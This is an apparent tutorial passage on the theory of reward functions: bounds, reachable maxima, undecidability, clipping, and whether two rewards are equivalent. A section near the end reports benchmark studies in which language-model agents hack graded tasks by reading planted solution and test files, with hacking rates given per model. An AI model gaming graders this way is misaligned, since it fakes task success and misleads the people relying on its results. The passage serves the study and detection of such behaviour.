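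The largest number in the list can be higher than any reward the agent could receive. Suppose the repeating machine had an extra row that gives a reward of 50 for the label "entered O" in internal state u0. The agent can enter O only from K, and by then the machine is in u1, so the agent never receives the 50. To find the exact maximum, the designer lists the pairs in the product that the agent can reach and takes the largest reward on the steps between them.

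The repeating machine's largest reward is 1, so with γ = 0.9 the general formula limits the return to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) gives a slightly tighter limit by counting the first reward exactly and applying the general formula only to the rest. Both actions in H give a reward of 0, so the limit from H is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best return the agent can actually get from H is much lower, about 3.32, because it can deliver at most once every three steps. It gets this return by moving at every step.

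The general formula allows for a reward of 1 at every step, which can't happen in this building. It is still useful when the designer doesn't know how the environment behaves, since it needs only Rmax and γ.

### Totals without discounting

If γ = 1, a bounded reward no longer guarantees a bounded return. In a deterministic environment, the return can grow without limit if and only if the product contains a reachable cycle whose rewards sum to more than 0. The designer can search for such a cycle.

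If such a cycle exists, the agent can repeat it any number of times, so the total can grow without limit. If there is none, removing every cycle from a run can't lower its total, because each cycle adds 0 or less. The shortened run visits no pair twice, so it has fewer steps than there are pairs, and its total is at most its number of steps times the largest reward. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds positive cycles quickly once the designer reverses the sign of every reward. Running it with the original signs finds negative cycles, which let the total fall without limit.

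The repeating machine has a positive cycle. The agent goes from (H, u0) to (K, u1) to (O, u0) and back to (H, u0), and receives a reward of 1 every three steps, so its total reaches 100 after 300 steps and keeps growing. The single-delivery machine has no positive cycle. It gives a reward only on the step from (K, u1) to (O, u2), and no path leads from u2 back to u1, so the total never exceeds 1.

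In a random environment, a positive cycle still means that some possible runs have arbitrarily high total rewards, but the agent may be unable to make those runs happen. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin at each step, with a reward of 1 for heads and −2 for tails. Heads followed by heads is a positive cycle, but the agent loses half a point per toss on average.

In *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) replace the cycle with an end component, a part of the MDP where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. If the best average reward per step in an end component is positive, some policy makes the total grow to infinity with probability 1. Linear programming can compute this average in polynomial time. If the best average is exactly 0, the agent may still be able to reach any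 target, however high. For example, if a fair coin gives 1 for heads and −1 for tails, the agent can toss until it is 1,000 ahead and then leave, and with probability 1 it will eventually get there. Baier and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that detects this case too. They assume whole-number rewards, but a designer can multiply a finite list of rational rewards by a common denominator to make them whole.

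Many tasks avoid the problem because their runs end. Suppose that from every state and under every policy, the run ends within n steps with probability at least p > 0. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that all expected totals are then finite. If every reward has absolute value at most m, each block of n steps adds at most mn to the total. A run that reaches one block reaches the next with probability at most 1 − p, so the expected total is at most mn/p. Individual runs can still have much higher totals. If a run may go on forever with no discounting, even a constant reward of 1 gives an infinite expected total.

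Model checkers such as Storm automatically compute the lowest and highest expected total rewards of a finite MDP, according to Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) in *J-P*. They add that a program with unbounded variables corresponds to an MDP with infinitely many states, which no tool can explore one by one.

### Reward programs

For reward programs that always halt and read histories of any length, all three questions are undecidable, but they differ in what an algorithm can confirm:

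| Question | Can an algorithm confirm every yes? | Can it confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is every reward between −B and B? | No | Yes |
| Is there any bound? | No | No |
| Is the return bounded? | No | No |

One can refute a false bound by running the reward program on longer and longer histories until one gives a reward outside the limits. No algorithm can confirm every true bound, because a program can return 0 until a simulated program M halts and B + 1 from then on, where B is the upper limit. This program stays within the bound only if M never halts, which no algorithm can confirm in every case where it is true.

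Whether any bound exists is harder, because a single reward, however large, is compatible with a larger bound. The simulation template, with a reward of n once M has halted, already ruled out confirming every bounded reward. Swapping its two outputs rules out confirming every unbounded one:

```
def rises_at_first(history):
    n = len(history) - 1              # steps taken so far
    return 0 if halts_within(M, w, n) else n
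```

This reward is bounded if and only if M halts on w. If M halts after t steps, the reward climbs to t − 1, then drops to 0 and stays there. If M never halts, the reward grows without limit. So an algorithm that could confirm that every unbounded reward is unbounded could also confirm every case in which M never halts on w.

A variant of an earlier program locates the difficulty exactly. The earlier one paid 1 whenever it found a new input on which a program halts, and this one pays the number of such inputs so far:

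```
def reward(history):
    n = len(history) - 1
    return sum(1 for x in range(n + 1) if halts_within(M, x, n))
```

This program always halts, since it simulates M on n + 1 inputs for at most n steps each. Its reward never falls as the history gets longer. If M halts on exactly five inputs, the reward climbs to 5 and stays there, and if M halts on infinitely many, the reward eventually passes every number. The reward is therefore bounded if and only if M halts on finitely many inputs. *Ramsey Theory and Bounding in Arithmetic* (2026), like Matos, lists this problem as Σ2-complete. Boundedness itself has the Σ2 form, with the bound as x and the history as y, so deciding whether a reward program has any bound is also Σ2-complete. This reduction, like the one before it, is derived here.

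If a device could always correctly decide whether a reward stays within a stated bound B, a designer could use it to test B = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The search would eventually find a bound if one existed, but would otherwise never end. Σ2-completeness implies that no algorithm using the device could decide, for every reward function, whether a bound exists.

Deciding whether the return is bounded is at least as hard. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a program gives a reward of (10/9)ᵏ at time step k whenever it finds a new input on which M halts. Discounting multiplies this by 0.9ᵏ, so each such reward adds exactly 1 to the return, and the return is bounded if and only if M halts on finitely many inputs. Without discounting, rewards of 1 are enough, so the problem can be this hard even when every reward is 0 or 1. De Blanc's theorem shows that, for the idealised agent, the expected values of a computable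 utility function exist if and only if the function is bounded. Deciding whether they exist is therefore also Σ2-complete.

A designer can still prove a bound for a particular program, often by following the range of each quantity through the code. *COBALT*, for example, multiplies the difference between two shares of passed tests by 0.1. Each share lies between 0 and 1, so this part of the reward lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounds on separate terms can be added to bound their sum, and a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is bounded whenever Φ is. A tool can automate this reasoning and will never report a false bound if it computes the ranges correctly, but it will find no bound for some bounded programs. For example, if a program's reward rises only after M halts, and M never halts, the reward is bounded, but a tool that can't establish that M never halts will find no bound.

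### Floating-point output

Most real reward code returns 64-bit floating-point numbers instead of exact rationals. The largest finite one is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the reward is always bounded if the code never returns infinity or "not a number". That bound is too large to be useful, since a reward of 10³⁰⁰ would ruin training as surely as an unbounded one. The designer needs to know whether the reward stays within a stated bound B that suits the task. This is still undecidable, because the reduction for a stated bound uses only the two values 0 and B + 1.

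Rounding can also bound code that looks unbounded. A floating-point counter that adds 1 at every step gets stuck at 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, because the next whole number has no exact representation and rounds back down.

A test for bounded rewards also has to catch infinity and not-a-number. In Python, multiplying the floating-point number 10²⁰⁰ by itself gives infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with not-a-number is false, so a test that rejects a reward only when `reward > B` accepts not-a-number. Accepting a reward only if `-B <= reward <= B` is safer, because not-a-number fails that test.

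### Clipping

The simplest way to guarantee a bound is to clip the output, replacing anything above B with B and anything below −B with −B. Clipping can still mishandle special values. In Python, `max(-1, min(1, r))` returns 1 when r is not-a-number, so a failed calculation results in the highest possible reward.

The guarantee holds whatever the rest of the code does, provided it halts, but the clipped reward is a different function and may favour different behaviour. Suppose the building's agent earns 5 for each delivery and 1 for each step it stays in H. With γ = 0.9, always moving has a return of 5 × 3.32 ≈ 16.6 and always staying has a return of 10, so the agent should deliver coffee. Clipping the reward to between −1 and 1 reduces the reward for a delivery to 1, the same as for a step spent in H. Always moving then has a return of 3.32 and always staying still has a return of 10, so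 the best policy is to stay in H.

The same thing happened with DQN, which learned to play many Atari games with a single set of settings and clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1. Most nonzero Atari rewards are at least 1 in size, so DQN learned to collect rewards often instead of maximising their sum. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari that doesn't carry over to other domains, and report that clipping sometimes led to qualitatively different behaviour. *DNA* (2022) introduces another learning algorithm and leaves clipping out for a similar reason. That algorithm still outperformed Rainbow DQN, a successor to DQN, on all five games compared.

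van Hasselt and colleagues propose to rescale what the network learns to predict instead of changing the reward. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and spread of the prediction targets, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same when the scale changes. If these statistics update with a step size of 10⁻⁴, the rescaled targets always stay between −100 and 100, whatever the rewards are. This protects the training process from very large numbers, but the reward itself may still be unbounded.

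Clipping does less harm if the designer already expects the reward to stay within B. If that expectation is right, the clipped function is identical to the original. The designer can also have the software record each reward that clipping changes and the history that produced it, since a single such record disproves the expected bound.

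## Can the maximal reward be reached?

Knowing that a reward never exceeds 1 doesn't tell a designer whether the agent can ever earn 1. The question has three versions, and a reward can pass one and fail another:

- Does the code return the value on any input at all?
- Does some run from the agent's starting state earn it?
- Do the rewards have a highest value that some run attains, or do they only approach a limit?

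The repeating machine with the extra row passes the first test but fails the second, so a unit test with invented inputs would produce its reward of 50 and mislead the designer. A reward of 1 − 1/n at step n fails the third test because it always rises but never reaches 1.

### Why it matters

If no run can earn the maximum, the agent gets no signal for the task. When every other reward is 0, all policies have a return of 0, so all are optimal and training has nothing to improve. The designer can't easily see the mistake, because an unreachable reward and a very rare one both produce long records of zeros. After ten thousand runs without a reward, the designer may not know whether to keep training or fix the reward function.

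The opposite problem occurs when the agent can earn the maximum in a way the designer didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the agent meets the formal requirements of a task but violates its purpose. It can happen with the single-delivery machine because the labels record which rooms the agent enters, so an agent that walks through the coffee room without picking up a cup still earns the reward of 1.

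### Searching the product

For a finite MDP with a reward machine, breadth-first search answers the question. It starts from the first pair of room and internal state, follows every action to every next pair that has a positive probability, notes the reward on each step, and continues from each new pair until there are no new ones. For the single-delivery machine it finds these pairs, in this order:

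| Pair | "Move" leads to | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| (H, u0) | (K, u1) | 0 |
| (K, u1) | (O, u2) | 1 |
| (O, u2) | (H, u2) | 0 |
| (H, u2) | (K, u2) | 0 |
| (K, u2) | (O, u2) | 0 |

Staying keeps the agent at the same pair and earns 0. The last row leads back to a pair already found, so the search stops with five of the nine pairs. The other four, (H, u1), (K, u0), (O, u0) and (O, u1), never occur. The second move is the earliest that any run can earn the reward of 1, because the search visits pairs in order of distance from the start.

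Suppose the designer wants the agent to visit the office before it gets its first coffee, and writes this machine. As before, combinations that aren't listed change nothing and give a reward of 0.

| Internal state | Label | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | entered O | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | entered K | u3 | 0 |
| u1 | entered K | u2 | 1 |

The only way out of H leads to K, which puts the machine in u3, and no label leads out of u3. The search finds four of the twelve pairs, (H, u0), (K, u3), (O, u3) and (H, u3), and every step between them earns 0. The top reward is therefore unreachable, although nothing looks wrong in the machine itself. An agent that starts in K would earn it at the third move, by going to O, then H, then back to K. The answer depends on both the machine and the building, so the designer has to repeat the search when either changes.

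The same search can also find unintended runs. Suppose the agent has a third action, "take", which picks up a cup in K, and each state also records whether the agent is holding one. The designer searches for a step that earns 1 while the agent's hands are empty, and finds one at the second step, whereas the intended run takes three. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a return of 0.9 and the intended run 0.81, so an optimal agent skips the cup. The search can find a violation only if someone has written down the intention in a form that fits the product.

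### When the outcome is random

In a random environment, the search shows whether the agent has any chance of earning the top reward, but not how good the chance is. Let p(x) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever earning it from pair x. Value iteration sets every p(x) to 0 and then repeatedly applies

p(x) ← max over actions a of Σ P(x'|x, a) · q(x, a, x'),

where q is 1 if the step earns the top reward and p(x') if it doesn't. After k rounds, p(x) is the agent's best chance within k steps.

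Suppose the door from K to O sticks, so that moving from K succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in K. Under the single-delivery machine, the values for (K, u1) are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 but not reaching it in any finite number of rounds.

A linear program gives the exact answer by finding the smallest non-negative numbers p(x) that are at least as large as the sum on the right for every action. For (K, u1), moving requires p ≥ 1/2 + p/2, so the smallest possible p is 1, and (H, u0) then also has p = 1. Choosing the smallest numbers is essential. After the delivery, the equations for the three remaining pairs require only that their values be equal, so 0.7 for all three would satisfy them, although the true probability is 0.

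### Reward programs with a declared maximum

Suppose the reward is a program that takes a history as input and always halts, and its designer has declared a maximum of 1. If some run in the building earns 1, a search can confirm it by running the program on every possible history of one step, then of two steps, and so on. The history it finds is a certificate that anyone can check. No algorithm can confirm every case in which 1 is unreachable. If the simulation template returns 1 once M has halted, the agent can earn 1 exactly if M halts on w, whatever the agent does and however simple the building is. Nor can an algorithm always estimate the probability of earning the maximum to within 0.4, because here that probability is 1 if M halts on w and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can only improve a lower bound on the probability, by working out the best chance of earning 1 within one step, then within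 two, and so on.

A designer might accept a checker that sometimes gives no verdict but never wrongly declares a maximum unreachable. Pérez-Acle proves that any such checker fails to certify infinitely many harmless programs, and shows how to write one that is only slightly longer than the checker. For rewards, the program contains its own text, as in the direct proof about boundedness. At step n it runs the checker on the first n possible certificates and returns 1 if the checker accepts one of them as proof that this very program never returns 1. If that ever happened, the program would return 1 and the checker would be wrong. Since the checker never makes this mistake, it accepts none of the certificates, so 1 is unreachable and the checker can't certify this. People can follow this argument and add the program to the checker's list by hand, but there will be another harmless program that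 the extended checker can't certify.

Such programs are rare among randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who writes short, simple rewards, but less so for one whose reward executes code written by the agent, because training may favour those rare programs.

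### The Goldbach reward

An unreachable maximum can also be hard to prove without any self-reference. An example is the earlier reward based on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In code, it looks like this:

```
def reward(history):
    even = 2 * len(history)           # 4 after the first step, then 6, 8, ...
    for p in range(2, even // 2 + 1):
        if is_prime(p) and is_prime(even - p):
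            return 0
    return 1
```

The agent's choices make no difference to this reward, so the agent can earn 1 if and only if the conjecture is false.

*A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) cites the work of Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi as the benchmark for computer searches. They checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception. The reward is therefore 0 for at least roughly the first 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take an agent more than 60,000 years at a million steps per second. The search does not rule out a reward of 1 at a later step.

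*Computational results on sums of a prime with squares or cubes* (September 2026) called the binary Goldbach conjecture "wide open". A preprint from November, *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), claims to prove it, but the claim needs independent checking. The preprint also mentions that many unverified proofs are already in circulation.

The status of such a problem can change quickly. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the proof. A similar proof of Goldbach's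 conjecture would show that this one reward never returns 1, but the general question would remain undecidable.

Pérez-Acle suggests using the Collatz conjecture in place of Goldbach's, but it doesn't fit as easily. Goldbach's conjecture works because a single finite calculation exposes any counterexample. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. A counterexample might be a number whose sequence grows forever, and no finite calculation that merely follows the sequence would reveal that. A reward that returned 1 only after finding a loop that avoids 1 would miss such a counterexample.

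### Maxima that rewards only approach

A designer who hasn't declared a maximum reward may want to know whether the rewards have a highest value. If they don't, there may be no best behaviour. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for its first delivery, and a delivery at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. With γ = 1, delivering one step later always gives a slightly higher reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal.

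With discounting, this example has an optimal policy. If γ = 0.9, the best delivery is at step 4, with a return of 0.9³ × 3/4 ≈ 0.55, because any later delivery loses more to the discount than it gains in reward. In a finite environment with a bounded reward and γ below 1, there is always an optimal policy, even if the rewards have no maximum, because rewards far in the future hardly affect the return.

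For reward programs, it is harder to decide whether a highest reward exists than whether a declared maximum is reachable. Let c be the count from the boundedness section, the number of inputs on which M has halted so far, and let the reward be 1 − 1/(1 + c). The reward starts at 0 and increases to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on as the count rises. If M halts on exactly three inputs, the reward eventually reaches 3/4 and stays there, so every sufficiently long run attains the highest value. If M halts on infinitely many inputs, the rewards approach 1 and a later reward exceeds each one, so there is no highest value. A highest value is therefore attained if and only if M halts on finitely many inputs, and deciding whether M does so is Σ2-complete.

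The question about rewards is no harder than that. The question is whether there is a possible history whose reward is at least as high as that of every other possible history, which has the Σ2 form. So "the highest value is attained" is Σ2-complete, and no algorithm can confirm all the yes answers or all the no answers. This reduction is also derived here.

Every reward in this example lies between 0 and 1, so clipping to that range wouldn't help. Rounding the rewards to finitely many values, such as finite floating-point numbers, would guarantee that the maximal reward can be reached, because one of those values must be the highest that occurs. The designer would still have to find out which one. A search that keeps the highest reward so far will eventually find it, but can't establish that no higher reward occurs unless the one it has found is the largest value the code could possibly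 return.

### Planting exploits in tasks that programs grade

In many tasks for language models, a program grades the agent's work and gives full marks if the work passes its tests. The designer usually knows that full marks are reachable, because a reference solution earns them, and worries about unintended ways of getting them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting some of these unintended ways and recording when an agent uses them.

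The method, published in May 2026, wraps an existing environment. The wrapper adds actions, such as listing and reading files, and leaves the original reward function unchanged. The designer also supplies functions that each take an observation and an action and return 1 if and only if that action triggers a planted exploit. All the agent's actions pass through the wrapper, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent triggered an exploit.

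Roth and colleagues applied this to 21 text games and four kinds of exploit: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's rules, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. One of the bugs lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi and so win in far fewer moves. Each of twelve models played five series of three games in every environment, and a series counted as a hack if the agent used a planted exploit at least once. The average hacking rate was 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for altering the opponent's input to 34.8% for the bugs. In separate experiments with five models, hacking mostly became more common as the games got harder, and explicit instructions not to hack reduced it but did not eliminate it.

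In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", and had the operating system log every time the agent read or wrote one of the planted files. Five models attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions. Of the 2,183 runs that finished, 359 (16.4%) touched the planted files. The table gives the rates for three of the five settings:

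| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic setting, because a designer who knew the exact weakness would normally remove it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini's rate went up.

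The log accurately records access to the files, but access isn't always cheating. The note in the folder describes the folder's contents and doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Reading a solution also doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn full marks.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, offers another way to be certain that an agent has hacked. Its tests contradict the task description, so an agent can earn full marks only in an unintended way. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on it, the models hacked between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked least often of the four, although it hacked most often of them in the August study. A low rate for one kind of exploit is therefore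 weak evidence about the rate for another.

Planted exploits also can't establish that a task has no others. The log of a finished run shows whether the agent opened a certain file, but proving that a task has no exploits means ruling them out in all possible runs. When graders can execute arbitrary code, no algorithm can do this for every task that has none. Roth and colleagues describe the August benchmark as "sound but not complete" and its rates as a lower bound, because an agent that fools the tests without opening the folder counts as honest. To reduce the number of unknown exploits, they chose a version of the tasks in which 28 had been revised after community review. The May method likewise assumes that the original environment has no bugs, which is hard to guarantee for complex software. For example, a dataset that Bercovich and other researchers released in 2026 contains 331 environments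 that agents can exploit, with 3,632 recorded examples.

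## Do two reward functions make the same policies optimal?

Suppose a designer rewrites the coffee reward. The original, R1, pays 1 for the move from K to O and 0 for everything else. The new version, R2, pays 1 whenever the next room is O. Among the steps that are possible in the building, the two differ on only one, because R2 also pays 1 for staying in O. Whether this matters depends on which of three relations the designer needs:

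1. The rewards have the same outputs for every possible step or history.
2. They rank all policies in the same order by expected return.
3. They make the same policies optimal in a given environment.

Each relation implies the next, but not the reverse. Doubling every reward in R1 changes the outputs but not the ranking of policies. To show that the third relation doesn't imply the second, let R3 be R1 with a penalty of 1 for every step the agent stays in K. Always moving is still the only optimal policy. An idle agent, which stays in H forever, has a return of 0 under both rewards. A slow courier goes to K, leaves it with a probability of 10% at each step, and stays in O once it gets there. Its expected return is about 0.47 under R1 and −3.79 under R3, so R1 ranks the courier above the idle agent and R3 ranks it below.

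### Hackable rewards

The full ranking of policies matters because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as with the idle agent and the courier. If one reward function is the designer's true goal and the other is a proxy used for training, a change that improves the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

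Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning only the attic half the time (0.5) than for always cleaning only the kitchen (0), even though these are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

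Random policies cause this problem in every finite environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem. Suppose the set of policies contains some policy together with all those whose action probabilities are slightly different. If two rewards each distinguish between at least some policies in the set, they are either hackable or rank the whole set identically. (The abstract of the 2022 paper leaves out the second possibility.)

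The proof is short for policies that may use the whole history. Suppose two rewards aren't hackable, and each distinguishes between some policies. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which to follow. Under each reward, any policy π has the same expected return as exactly one such mixture. If the mixtures for the two rewards had different weights, a mixture with a weight in between would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the rewards would be hackable. The weights are therefore equal, and both rewards rank every policy by the weight its mixture gives to the best policy.

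For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues stated that every reward has a partner that distinguishes between some of the policies, ranks the set differently, and isn't hackable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof used but didn't state, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. The claim fails for two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. If two rewards each distinguish between the policies, they rank them either the same way or in opposite ways, and opposite rankings make the rewards hackable.

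### Optimal actions in finite tables

For reward tables in a finite, fully observed MDP, an algorithm can decide all three relations. Comparing outputs means comparing entries. To compare optimal policies, the designer calculates the best return available after each action in each room. For R1 and R2 with γ = 0.9, these are:

| Room | R1, move | R1, stay | R2, move | R2, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
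| H | 3.32 | 2.99 | 9 | 8.1 |
| K | 3.69 | 3.32 | 10 | 9 |
| O | 2.99 | 2.69 | 8.1 | 10 |

The rewards are the same in H and K but differ in O. Under R1 the agent should fetch another coffee, while under R2 it should stay in the office forever.

The calculation has to be exact because actions can tie. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in H and 271/90 for each delivery. Always staying in H and always moving then both have a return of exactly 10, so both are optimal. Rounding 271/90 to 3.01 lowers the return from moving to about 9.996, which makes staying the only optimal choice. Policy iteration can avoid rounding if the rewards, the probabilities and γ are rational, because the returns are then rational too. It starts with any policy that picks one action per state, finds that policy's returns by solving a system of linear equations, switches to better actions wherever there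 are any, and repeats until there are none. Each switch improves the policy and there are finitely many such policies, so the procedure stops.

Comparing optimal actions in every state can be too strict if the agent always starts in the same place. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each step the agent stays in H, and another gives 1 for each step it stays in H or in O. In O, the first makes moving optimal and the second makes staying optimal. But an agent that starts in H should stay there under both, so it never reaches O. For a fixed start, the designer should compare optimal actions only in states the agent can reach by acting optimally.

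The answer also depends on the environment. If the agent could not wait in the office because every action in O sent it back to H, R1 and R2 would give identical rewards on every possible step. So a designer who compares rewards in an inaccurate model of the building may get the wrong answer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related result for a single reward. If two models of an environment rank the policies differently, and neither gives all policies the same return, then the two models rank some pair of history-dependent policies in opposite orders.

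### The ranking of all policies

There are infinitely many random policies, so a designer can't compare the rankings one pair at a time. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a characterisation that makes this unnecessary. In a finite MDP where every state is reachable and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

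- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- adding a potential-based shaping term;
- changing how the reward for an action depends on the next state, without changing its expected value.

In the three-room building, the third change affects only the twelve table entries for impossible steps, since every action has a single outcome.

To test for such a combination, the designer picks any policy π and calculates its expected return V(s) from each state s. The designer then replaces each reward with

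c(s, a) = expected value of r(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s).

This is what the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Shaping and the third change leave c the same, and multiplying the reward by a number multiplies c by the same number. So two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one list of c values is a positive multiple of the other.

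The simplest choice of π in the building is always staying, which makes every c value for staying 0. The table includes a fourth reward, R4, which at first sight has the wrong sign, since it charges the agent 3 for a delivery:

| Reward | Nonzero rewards | c for moving from H, K, O |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 for K to O | 0, 1, 0 |
| R2 | 1 for K to O, 1 for staying in O | 0, 10, −10 |
| R3 | 1 for K to O, −1 for staying in K | −9, 11, 0 |
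| R4 | 4.5 for H to K, −0.5 for staying in K, −3 for K to O | 0, 2, 0 |

R4's list is twice R1's, so R4 ranks every policy as R1 does. R4 is R1 doubled, plus shaping with Φ(K) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Neither R2's list nor R3's is a positive multiple of R1's.

If two rewards fail the test, a STARC distance measures how far apart they are. It scales both lists to the same size and takes the difference between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the rankings are identical. It also limits, up to a constant factor, how much true return the agent can lose by switching to a policy that the other reward ranks at least as high. In 49,152 comparisons on random MDPs with 32 states, one such distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that does not depend on how the environment behaves.

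Estimating the distance from samples makes it less useful for confirming that two rewards are equivalent. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90, probably because the calculation adds absolute values, so random errors don't cancel. The estimate for the negated reward was higher, at 1.71, so the measure still put the rewards in a sensible order.

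### Reward machines

To compare the outputs of two reward machines, the designer runs them on the same labels and searches the pairs of internal states they can reach together. If some label gives different rewards in a reachable pair, the machines differ. If the machines have m and n internal states, there are at most mn pairs, so the shortest label sequence for which their rewards differ has at most mn labels.

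A sharper limit is m + n − 1. Suppose we group the internal states of both machines by the rewards they give on every label sequence of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Longer sequences can only split groups. Once a round splits none, no later round will, because each round depends only on the groups from the one before. If the machines differ, there are at least two groups after the first round, and never more than m + n, so the splitting ends by round m + n − 1.

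The repeating machine has two internal states and the single-delivery machine has three, so a sequence of four labels must be enough to tell them apart. The shortest sequence that does so is "entered K, entered O, entered K, entered O", because only the repeating machine rewards the second delivery.

Machines can also differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces, as with the repeating machine and its version with the unreachable reward of 50. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found this when their algorithm learned a reward machine for a car that has to follow right-of-way rules. In a typical run, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence the car could produce. To ignore impossible sequences, the designer searches triples of a room and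 one internal state from each machine. The shortest run that reveals a difference then has at most |S|mn steps, where |S| is the number of rooms.

The designer can also use the triples to compare optimal actions, by solving the product of the building with each machine and checking whether the two sets of optimal actions are equal at every reachable triple. For the repeating and single-delivery machines, five of the 18 triples are reachable. The sets are equal until the first delivery and differ right after it, at (O, u0, u2). Moving is the only optimal action there under the repeating machine, while every action is optimal under the single-delivery machine because it gives no further reward. Always moving is therefore optimal under both machines, but stopping after one delivery is optimal only under the single-delivery machine.

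To check whether two rewards rank all policies the same way, the designer writes both as tables over the reachable triples and compares their c values. This comparison also covers policies that use the whole history, because each has the same visit counts on the triples as some policy that looks only at the current triple.

### What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward machine

A designer may want to recover a reward machine from an agent's behaviour alone. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) determines which machines can be distinguished this way. It assumes that the observer knows the environment and the probability of each action after each label sequence, but sees neither the rewards nor the internal states. Two machines that lead to the same action probabilities are policy-equivalent, and the observer cannot distinguish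 them however much behaviour it sees.

If the true machine has at most u internal states, label sequences of length |S|u² are enough for the algorithm to find a policy-equivalent machine. The proof uses the same triples, because any longer sequence visits one of them twice, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that ends at the same triple. Shorter sequences than the limit are often enough. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, the limit is 256 labels if the observer knows that four internal states suffice, but sequences of six labels were enough to recover the machine up to the names of its states.

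In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in two arrangements, one after the other, while avoiding a third. Success earns 1 at every step from then on. Passing through the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The robot acts at random in both final states because its actions no longer affect its reward, so an observer can't distinguish success from failure by what the robot does next. When the algorithm was allowed four internal states, it found more than 1,000 ways to arrange the states and transitions that were consistent with the robot's behaviour. A machine with only three states also explained it.

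These results apply to agents that maximise the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent chooses the better action more often the larger its advantage, so its behaviour contains more information than a list of optimal actions. For example, it would behave differently under R1 and R3, although always moving is the only optimal policy under both without the bonus. Doubling R1 would also make the agent act less randomly, even though it wouldn't change the ranking of policies by expected reward.

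### Reward programs

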